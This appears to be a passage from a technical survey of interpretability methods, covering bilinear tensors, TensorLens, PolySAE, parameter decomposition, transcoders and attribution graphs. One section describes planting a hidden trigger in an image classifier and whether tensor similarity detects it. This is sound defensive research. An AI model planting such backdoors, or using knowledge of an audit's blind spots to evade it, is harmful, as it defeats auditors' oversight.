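*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from a single MLP layer to attention. A normal attention head turns its scores into attention weights with softmax, which is not a polynomial. In bilinear attention, each head computes two sets of scores and multiplies them, without softmax. Each score is a product of two states, and the head multiplies the pair of scores by the state it copies, so its output is a polynomial of degree five. If every part of a model is a polynomial, one very large tensor describes the whole model. The layers' weights already store this tensor in compressed form, so nobody has to write it out.

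Comparing symmetric tensors is a way to measure whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing weights directly doesn't work, because different weights can give the same function. For example, one neuron can compute x1 · x2 directly, and two neurons can compute it as (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4. The weight matrices have different shapes, but the symmetric tensors are identical. Comparing outputs on test data can miss differences, because two networks can agree on all the test data and differ elsewhere.

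Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tensors. For a single layer with one output, it equals

similarity(A, B) = avg[A(x) B(x)] / √( avg[A(x)²] · avg[B(x)²] )

where the averages run over all possible inputs, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution. Algebra gives these averages exactly from the weights, so there is no need to sample any inputs. The similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. If we kept only the first term of x1 · x2, which is (x1 + x2)²/4, the similarity to the full product would be 0.58.

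The guarantee is weaker for networks with several layers. Making the full tensor symmetric would take too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do it one layer at a time. Two networks can then compute the same function in different steps and still get a low score. For example, one network might square x1 and x2 and then multiply the results, while another multiplies x1 by x2 and then squares the result. Both compute x1² · x2², but the layer-by-layer formula gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still shows that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale.

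The first tests used networks with one bilinear layer. One network learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This task is a standard example of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Comparing checkpoints from throughout training showed three groups, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorised solution and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%, which the accuracy curve could not show.

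A second network learned to read house numbers in photographs. The researchers then trained it further to respond to a hidden trigger, by adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the training images and labelling those images 9. Afterwards the trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images was still 81%. To score a similarity measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period, before or after the change, and subtracted the average between checkpoints from different periods. A higher score means that the measure separates the two periods more clearly.

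| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, only the part for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Testing with the trigger works best, but the tester must already know the trigger. Tensor similarity detects the change without any images and locates it at the digit 9. It does not show what the trigger looks like, and it requires checkpoints from before the trigger was added, so an auditor who has only the finished model cannot use it.

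The last test was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several periods separated by sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nobody knows what the model learned in each period, so this result shows that the method runs on a small language model, but not that its divisions are correct. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at identifying the components responsible.

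### What the changed architecture costs

A model has an exact tensor only if it was designed to have one. Tarasov and colleagues note that an MLP layer with a nonlinear activation has no exact tensor, and that deployed models still use gated MLPs with a nonlinearity by default. The two-layer language model also needed a different normalisation, which divides every position by a number computed from the first token.

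The drop in performance seems to be small, at least at the sizes tested so far. Pearce and colleagues compared MLP types in a small model of about 30 million parameters. With the same amount of data, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated layer. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to match the bilinear loss. With the same training time, the difference disappeared, because the bilinear layer runs faster. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) replaced both the MLP layers and softmax attention in models of 500 million parameters, which then needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for caveats, Riggs puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better.

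*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that plain bilinear layers lag behind the best gated layers in some settings. It proposes an activation function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

It may also be possible to convert a model after training. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is z · sigmoid(βz), where β is normally 1. When β is 0, the sigmoid is always 0.5 and the function is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 while fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than after the same fine-tuning without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. But the attention heads kept their softmax, so only the MLP layers became exactly readable. Fine-tuning could also have changed how the model works, so an explanation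 of the converted model might not apply to the original.

Spending a few percent more on training would be acceptable for many purposes if it produced a model that people could understand, but no one has yet shown that it does. These models allow exact algebra, but the interpretable examples come from single layers. There is also no evidence at the scale of current commercial models, where a few percent of the training budget is a lot of money.

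### One tensor for one run of an ordinary transformer

To analyze an existing model without removing its nonlinearities, researchers can split the weight matrices one at a time, as parameter decomposition does, or build a tensor that holds for only one input. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *TensorLens*, writing the whole transformer as a single fourth-order tensor.

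They run the model on a text and then freeze everything that makes it nonlinear. The attention weights keep their values from that run, and so do the scales in each normalisation. In the MLP layers, each neuron's activation function φ(z) becomes multiplication by the fixed number φ(z)/z. RelP uses the same rule to improve attribution patching. With all of this frozen, every component is linear, and so is the model as a whole (apart from constants):

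output(i) = Σ over j of T(i, j) x(j)

Here x(j) is the embedding at position j, and T(i, j) is a matrix containing the effect of each coordinate of x(j) on each coordinate of the output at position i. The formula for a single attention head has the same form, with a(i, j) · OV in place of T(i, j), so Atad and colleagues call the tensor a generalised attention map. The tensor needs four indices because attention mixes information across positions and MLP layers mix it across coordinates.

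For L tokens and D coordinates, the tensor has L²D² entries. On the 14-token store prompt, GPT-2 small's tensor would have about 116 million entries, nearly as many as the model has weights. Each prompt would need its own tensor. Atad and colleagues compute only the part for one output position, which would have about 8 million entries for this prompt. They also reduce each matrix T(i, j) to a single number, for example by measuring how much position j contributes to the output at position i. Even so, memory limited their experiments to models of about a billion parameters and texts of moderate length.

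The tensor reproduces the model's output exactly on the text it came from, but may predict poorly what happens when the text changes. For example, freezing one of the two factors of x² at x = 3 gives 3x, which matches x² at that point because both equal 9. At x = 4, 3x is 12, while x² is 16. An approximation based on the slope at 3 gives 9 + 6 = 15, which is much closer. Freezing divides up the output of one run but, unlike a slope, doesn't describe how the output responds to small changes.

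The difference matters for attention. In the store prompt, the second "John" affects the answer mainly by shifting the name mover heads' attention towards "Mary". The frozen attention weights already include that shift, so the tensor would show the answer as coming from "Mary" and largely leave out why the heads attended to that name.

Atad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error for a changed input X + ε:

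error ≤ ‖T‖ · ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

where F is the real model and ‖·‖ measures size. The last term is the actual change in the model's output. Someone who predicted no change at all would have an error equal to that term alone, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the tensor predicts any better than that. The case for the tensor has to come from experiments.

In one set of experiments, the researchers used the tensor to rank the parts of an input by importance, masked up to 30% of them, starting with the most important, and measured how much the model's final state changed. If the ranking is good, masking the first few parts should change the state a lot. They compared the tensor with eight ways of combining ordinary attention maps. On the image model DeiT-Base, the best version of the tensor scored above 0.82, and every other method scored below 0.6. On BERT, the tensor scored 0.158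 and the other methods scored below 0.09.

The advantage mostly disappeared on models that predict the next token. On Pythia-1B, the tensor and a simple average of adjusted attention maps both scored 3.708, and on Phi-1.5 the average did better, 0.934 to 0.892. Atad and colleagues suggest that such models rely mostly on nearby tokens, which makes the test less informative. That may be right, but most interpretability research is about these models, and the simple average ranked their input tokens as well as the tensor did with far less computation.

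The second experiment tested whether tensors carry over to new inputs. For a relation such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, Atad and colleagues averaged the tensors of three examples and applied the result to other occupations. They counted how often the averaged tensor gave the same top answer as Pythia-1B. On most relations it beat an earlier linear method based on Jacobians, although on some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both were close to chance. The earlier method was designed to start from a middle layer, but here it started from the input embeddings to make the two comparable. The result suggests that averaged tensors capture something general about a relation, but it doesn't show that they beat the earlier method when that method is used as designed.

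A bilinear layer's tensor is the same for every input, so a statement about its eigenvectors also holds for untested texts. A TensorLens tensor covers far more of the model but describes only a single run. Averaging many of these tensors, as with Jacobians, shows general tendencies but loses exactness.

### Letting features multiply

Tensors can also make sparse autoencoders more expressive without any change to the model. An ordinary autoencoder adds up its active features. It can therefore represent "Starbucks" only with a dedicated feature or as the sum of features such as "star" and "coffee", which would look the same as a text that happens to mention both. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder add extra directions for pairs and triples of features:

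x̂ = c + Σ f(i) d(i) + Σ f(i) f(j) d(i, j) + Σ f(i) f(j) f(k) d(i, j, k)

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own direction. So PolySAE compresses the feature strengths into fewer numbers, typically 64, then squares and cubes them. If one of these numbers is 0.6 · star + 0.8 · coffee, its square contains the term 0.96 · star · coffee, which is nonzero only when both features are active. All pairs share the same 64 output directions, in different proportions. On GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters.

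Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four models with up to two billion parameters. It reconstructed activations about as well as standard sparse autoencoders. They also measured how well the best single feature could classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. PolySAE scored about 8 points higher on average, with gains ranging from 12 points on GPT-2 small to 3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

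The gain also shrinks or reverses when five features are allowed instead of one. On GPT-2 small with TopK autoencoders, PolySAE scored 77.9 with one feature, against 67.1 for the ordinary version. With five features, the scores were 84.7 and 82.3. On Gemma, the ordinary TopK autoencoder was ahead by 7 points with five features. So PolySAE's gain seems to come more from concentrating information about a topic in fewer features than from capturing information that ordinary autoencoders miss.

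To check whether the interactions are meaningful, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 feature pairs on how well the combination matched the concept the two features together suggest. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. They also report that an interaction's strength is almost unrelated to how often the two features occur together (a correlation of 0.06), while the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features is closely related to how often they co-occur (0.82). The comparison is somewhat uneven because covariance is computed from how features vary together in text, while the interaction strengths come from the decoder's weights.

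The steering experiment is weaker evidence about interactions than it seems, because it did not use the interaction direction d(i, j). For 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 small towards two features at once by adding d(i) + d(j), the sum of the features' individual directions. With PolySAE's features for Canada and oil, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline, while with the same features from an ordinary autoencoder it named the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than the ordinary autoencoder's did for 21 of the 27 concepts. This shows that PolySAE learns better single features, but not whether the model uses the interactions.

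*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) puts the multiplication in the encoder instead. Each feature is a quadratic form of the state, like an output of a bilinear layer, and its eigenvectors show which directions it combines. Such a feature can respond to a curved region of activation space, whereas a standard feature responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. In Qwen 3.5, one feature responds to years and another to tokens related to the United States, with visible clusters inside the region. The autoencoder reconstructs products of the state's coordinates rather than the coordinates themselves, so it cannot distinguish a state from its negative.

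Dooms and colleagues trained versions with different assumptions about the shape of features. The dictionaries had different entries but covered the same subspace of the input, so the subspace may be a more reliable finding than any individual feature in it. This would also help explain why ordinary dictionaries change so much with the random seed.

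## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights of an ordinary transformer

Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary transformer, with softmax and the other nonlinearities left in place. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, here called pieces, plus a remainder Δ:

W = Σ over c of u(c) v(c)ᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads the direction v(c) from its input and writes the direction u(c). The aim is to split the weights so that the model needs only a few pieces on any one input.

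### Why the weights alone don't settle the split

The singular value decomposition is a poor fit for superposition because it never gives more pieces than the matrix's rank, and their directions must be perpendicular. For example, three features might be stored as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A matrix that reads each arrow and writes it out again is the sum of three pieces, one for each feature, and equals 1.5 times the identity matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into two perpendicular directions, but any perpendicular pair works equally well, so the result does not identify the three features.

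Allowing more pieces than the rank lets a split include all three, but the weights don't determine which split is right. For example, five arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, each with weight 0.6, add up to the same matrix. Parameter decomposition therefore uses the model's behaviour to choose between splits. If an input doesn't need a piece, removing that piece should leave the output unchanged.

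*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits a network into components that are each as large as the network itself, and uses attributions to select a few of them for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses rank-one components instead, and a second network trained to predict which of them the model can do without. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) applies the stochastic version to a toy transformer with induction heads and to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

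### Importance values, masks and five losses

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

At every token position, each piece gets an importance value g between 0 and 1. The value is 0 if removing all or part of the piece there leaves the output unchanged, and 1 if it changes the output. A separate transformer predicts these values from the model's internal states. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times the 28 million it helps to explain, and nobody has interpreted it.

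To test the predictions, training multiplies each piece by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1. The remainder always has importance 0. The model then runs with the masked matrices, and training penalises the KL divergence from its original output. It does this once with random values of r and once with values that a second optimiser has adjusted to do as much damage as it can, which is the adversarial part.

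| Loss | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks | The model can do without the unneeded pieces in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance minimality | High importance values | Few pieces per input |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important at many positions | One job per piece |
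| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | Pieces that add up to the original weights |

The frequency loss is meant to split up rank-one matrices that do two unrelated jobs, for example one when the input points along v(c) and another when it points the opposite way. Suppose such a piece is fully important at 8 positions in a batch. Splitting it into two pieces with 4 positions each leaves the total importance at 8, so the importance loss doesn't favor the split. The frequency loss multiplies each piece's total importance s by log₂(1 + s), so the split lowers it from 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6.

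The method is structural in that it produces a list of rank-one matrices, but it uses a causal criterion, ablation, to choose them. The matrices therefore depend on the text used to find them, unlike the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it an advantage over activation patching that they don't have to choose a replacement value for an activation. But scaling a matrix to zero also involves choosing a value, because it sets the matrix's contribution to zero.

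### Why removal has to work in any combination

Imagine that on some input, piece A adds 3 to the logit difference and piece B subtracts 3.

| Mask on A | Mask on B | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

If we always removed A and B together, we would compare only the first two rows and conclude that the model needs neither. The other rows show that the output depends on both, so both should have an importance of 1.

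If researchers tested only joint removal, worthless decompositions would also pass. For example, a decomposition could have one piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Removing all the unimportant pieces would always leave the right output, but the pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The stricter rule excludes this decomposition because a mask can switch on pieces that belong to other texts and spoil the output. The rule also lets researchers combine explanations, since the pieces needed for one text, together with those needed for another, should still give the right output on both.

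The rule is too strict if taken literally, though. Suppose superposition makes 10,000 unused pieces each add +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction. An attacker who keeps only the positive half gets a total of about 50, even though the model isn't really using any of the pieces. In evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the attack use the same r for a piece on every text in a batch, so that it has to exploit flaws that recur across texts rather than the noise in one of them.

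### The test on a four-layer model

The target model has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 were important at each token position. The total in use is below the matrices' combined maximum rank of 18,432, although the number used for a single matrix may exceed that matrix's maximum rank.

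| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every piece, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. This measure is harsh, since a loss 0.01 higher already corresponds to 18% less training compute. Keeping only the pieces with importance above 0 raises perplexity from about 15 to 19. Bushnaq and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues' autoencoder recovered only 10% of the compute on GPT-4 and replaced just one layer, but percentages from such different models are hard to compare.

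The decomposition does much worse under attack. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. So a long enough attack can severely distort the output by changing only the pieces that are supposed to be unimportant, along with the remainder.

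Some of that damage may come from the harmless kind of noise, but nobody knows how much. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard: the decomposition should survive the ablations that researchers would realistically want to perform. They also expect that a better attack during training would make the pieces substantially more robust. Their standard seems fine for editing a model but rather weak for explaining one, because people think of trying only the ablations they already have a hypothesis about.

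### Six pieces or 150

The attack matters most when researchers look for the circuit behind one prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her". When the search simply removed all other pieces, six were enough. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Together, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's.

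Under attack, the six pieces gave "her" a probability below 0.0005. Including the attack in the search increased the set to 150 pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six pieces can produce the word, but they leave out whatever suppresses the computations that favour other words.

A second prompt allows an independent check. After "< u , v" the original model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention pieces in layer 1 (counting from zero) lowers this to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. When the researchers masked everything else in the simple way, removing the same kind of pieces from the circuit left the probability at about 1. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

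In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says these results cast doubt on most circuits that other methods have found. This is a fair worry about claims that a circuit is complete, and Wang and colleagues had already reported that their Mary and John circuit failed a test that searched for the most damaging sets of heads. The worry is less serious for claims that a circuit is sufficient.

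### Attention computations spread over several heads

The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A single piece can therefore write to several heads at once. Up to a constant factor, the attention score of head h between positions i and j is a sum over pairs of one query piece c and one key piece c′:

score(h, i, j) = Σ over c, c′ of (v(c) · x(i)) × (u(c, h) · R u(c′, h)) × (v(c′) · x(j))

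Here u(c, h) is the part of the piece's write direction that belongs to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Researchers can therefore study each pair's contribution separately in every head.

In layer 1, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others put smaller shares there. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a single pair of pieces, which interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, though the evidence is weak.

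The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which draws attention back to the last boundary in the text. A more selective query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seemed". It pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there", mainly in two heads, and so detects phrases like "there is". The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

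The weights of these pieces spread over many heads, but this is not strong evidence, since nothing in the training pushes a piece into one head. Ablating the query piece gives better evidence. However, this piece is important at 96.7% of positions and its partner at 99.8%. Pieces that are important almost everywhere are the hardest for the method to get right, because it separates two computations by finding inputs that need only one of them. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a member of the team expects trouble if a layer has many circuits that are in use on every token. Layer 1 is also an odd layer to rely on, since it has only 848 pieces in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is somewhat pathological.

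### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either transcoders or masked pieces and measured how much the loss rose. With the usual training for each method, the pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But they trained the pieces to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's output.

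The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. The table shows the rise in loss, so lower is better. Each transcoder receives the original model's states in one set-up, and states that contain the errors of earlier transcoders in the other.

| Method | Tested as in training | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original states | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
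| Transcoders trained on states with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders match or beat the pieces under the conditions they were built for, but fail badly under other conditions. This supports the claim that the pieces are closer to what the MLP layers compute, but not the claim that they describe those layers more compactly.

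Unlike sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition doesn't split its pieces further when given more capacity. Across an eightfold range of capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The rule about combinations explains why. If ten near-copies shared one job and only one of them counted as important at a time, a mask could also switch on the other nine and make the output far too large.

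Although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves differ between runs. Across runs with different random seeds, the write directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their closest matches. Transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training and 0.44 when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a space of equally faithful decompositions, in which case a single run gives only one of the valid ways to divide up the weights.

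### Editing one piece by hand

Each piece has one read direction and one write direction, so we can change what the model does in a particular situation by replacing a piece's write direction. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in an MLP layer that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on other colons. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit for "o", so that the model completes emoticons as surprised faces.

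They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank change to a model's weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers chose this behaviour because a few pieces seemed to be dedicated to it, so it is a favourable case for manual editing. The edit shows that the label on this piece was right, and this kind of editing might be useful when there are few training examples.

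### Does it work on larger models?

The team's announcement calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but the first outside test was less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied adversarial parameter decomposition to one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one text from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma, it was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% for pieces from the paper's own method.

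Cao and colleagues blame the training signal, which must travel back from the final output through all the later layers. Their method instead compares outputs at the matrix itself, and it switches each piece on or off together with a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder. Adding the local comparison to the adversarial method helped but did not close the gap. On GPT-2 small, their method also found pieces for several known steps of the Mary and John circuit, including detecting the repeated name, without using the circuit in training.

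These results come from a competing group's tests on three matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their own method usually needs a lot of tuning on each new model. The competing method also leaves out the adversarial loss, because Cao and colleagues found that this and related losses had mixed or negative effects. The pieces it finds in an eight-billion-parameter model are easier to interpret, but the method does not train them to be removable in any combination, and it is unclear how they would perform under adversarial attack.

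## Using the tools together, and what happens when they disagree

No single tool gives a complete explanation, so researchers combine them. The table shows what each tool needs, what it produces and which questions it leaves unanswered.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers | Question it cannot answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One state | A score for every token | Which tokens does the unembedding favour here? | Does the model use this? | One matrix multiplication |
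| Tuned lens | One state and a trained map | A score for every token | What will the final output probably be? | Has the model worked it out yet? | Under an hour of training on eight GPUs |
| Jacobian lens | One state and averaged derivatives | A score for every token | Which words does this state tend to make likelier, now or later? | Does it do so on this prompt? | One backward pass per coordinate for each fitting prompt |
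| Activation patching | Two prompts and a state to swap | A change in the output | Does the difference between the prompts pass through here? | What does the state contain? | One run per state |
| Attribution patching | Two prompts | An estimated effect for every state | Which states are worth patching? | Is the estimate right? | Three passes in total |
| Path patching | Two prompts, a sender and a receiver | A change in the output | Which later component uses this one? | What does the signal mean? | Up to four runs per connection |
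| Sparse autoencoder | States from a large body of text | A dictionary of features | Which recurring patterns make up this state? | How does the model compute or use them? | Training for every layer |
| Tensor decomposition | The weights of a bilinear layer | Eigenvectors | Which input directions combine to produce this output? | Which of them matter on real text? | Little computation, but a changed architecture |
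| Parameter decomposition | Weights and text | Rank-one pieces | Which parts of the weights does this prediction need? | What does each part mean? | Training a second network, larger than the model in the main test |

### The usual order of work

The order depends largely on how much computation each tool needs, so in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend screening candidates with gradient estimates before patching. On the store prompt, a researcher might use a lens to find the layers where "Mary" becomes more likely than "John", rank the heads by attribution patching, and patch the highest-ranked ones. Path patching would then show which heads provide their input, and a sparse autoencoder could split those heads' outputs into features. Finally, the researcher would change the features and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

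Any of the low-compute steps can discard an important component. A lens applied at the last token can't show what a head at an earlier token contributes, and a gradient can miss a head whose attention is saturated. Patching some of the discarded components too, as Kramár and colleagues do, helps catch these mistakes.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied attribution patching to autoencoder features instead of heads or neurons. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each one writes a state as

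x = c + Σ over i of f(i) d(i) + ε

The error ε is whatever the features miss, here 1–15% of the variance. Because the sum is exact, we can treat the features and the errors as parts of the model without changing its output. If g is the gradient of the metric with respect to x, and primes mark values from the second prompt, the estimated effect of feature i is

effect(i) = (f′(i) − f(i)) · (g · d(i))

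These estimates and the matching one for the error, g · (ε′ − ε), add up to g · (x′ − x), which is attribution patching's estimate for the whole state. For example, a feature for plural nouns might have strength 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". If each unit of strength raises log P(are) − log P(is) by 0.6, the feature's estimated effect is 1.2, which would multiply the ratio P(are)/P(is) by about 3.3.

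The researchers used integrated gradients because the simple estimate was too low in early layers. They kept the features and errors whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, then scored the connections between them in a similar way.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error nodes explained most of the model's preference for the right verb form, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of features. Each error node is a whole vector, so it can carry a lot of information, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits. The "neurons" also included arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream and of layer outputs. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 real neurons for subject-verb agreement in a much larger model.

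Marks and colleagues also studied a smaller circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect that the subject is singular, others detect the end of the relative clause, and others promote the matching verb form. This algorithm is sensible, but keeping the circuit small enough to label by hand meant leaving out most of the behaviour. The 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

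The strongest evidence that these circuits are useful comes from a deliberately flawed classifier. The researchers trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. They found a circuit of 67 features for its predictions, examined the features, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and removed them. The table gives accuracy on biographies balanced by gender and profession. The last column gives accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier handled worst.

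| Classifier | Right profession | Prediction matches gender | Right profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the flawed data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The people choosing the features saw no balanced examples, yet the repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. An ordinary probe trained on the same flawed data could not have separated the two signals.

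### Attribution graphs

An MLP layer applies a nonlinear step between its input and its output, so the effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on what else is active. The analysis of the "not good" circuit avoided this problem by using a model with bilinear layers, and attribution graphs avoid it by using transcoders.

A transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output using a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same state that it reads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

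a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over k ≤ ℓ of D(k, ℓ) a(k)

Here a(ℓ) holds the strengths of layer ℓ's features, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output, and E and D are learned matrices. If a model strengthens the same concept at several layers in a row, one cross-layer feature can stand for the whole sequence. In one example, this shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Combining layers this way can also hide real steps, such as "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer.

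Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives what the researchers call a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest ones.

That is too inaccurate for studying a single answer, so the method makes two corrections for each prompt. It adds error nodes, which are constant vectors equal to the difference between each MLP's real and predicted outputs. It also freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales, as TensorLens does. The result matches the model's output exactly on that prompt only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

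With everything else frozen, each feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes (plus constants). The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s, t) = a(s) · w(s, t)

where a(s) is the strength of s and w(s, t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose "Texas" has strength 2 and weight 0.5 towards "say Austin", "say a capital" has strength 1.5 and weight 0.4, and an error node contributes 0.2. The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. If the threshold is 1.5, "say Austin" is active, but without "Texas" the total would be 0.8 and it would be off.

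Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning step keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

This approach calculates the connections exactly for the frozen model, whereas sparse feature circuits estimate them from gradients. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source version that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters and needs only one prompt.

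### From Dallas to Austin

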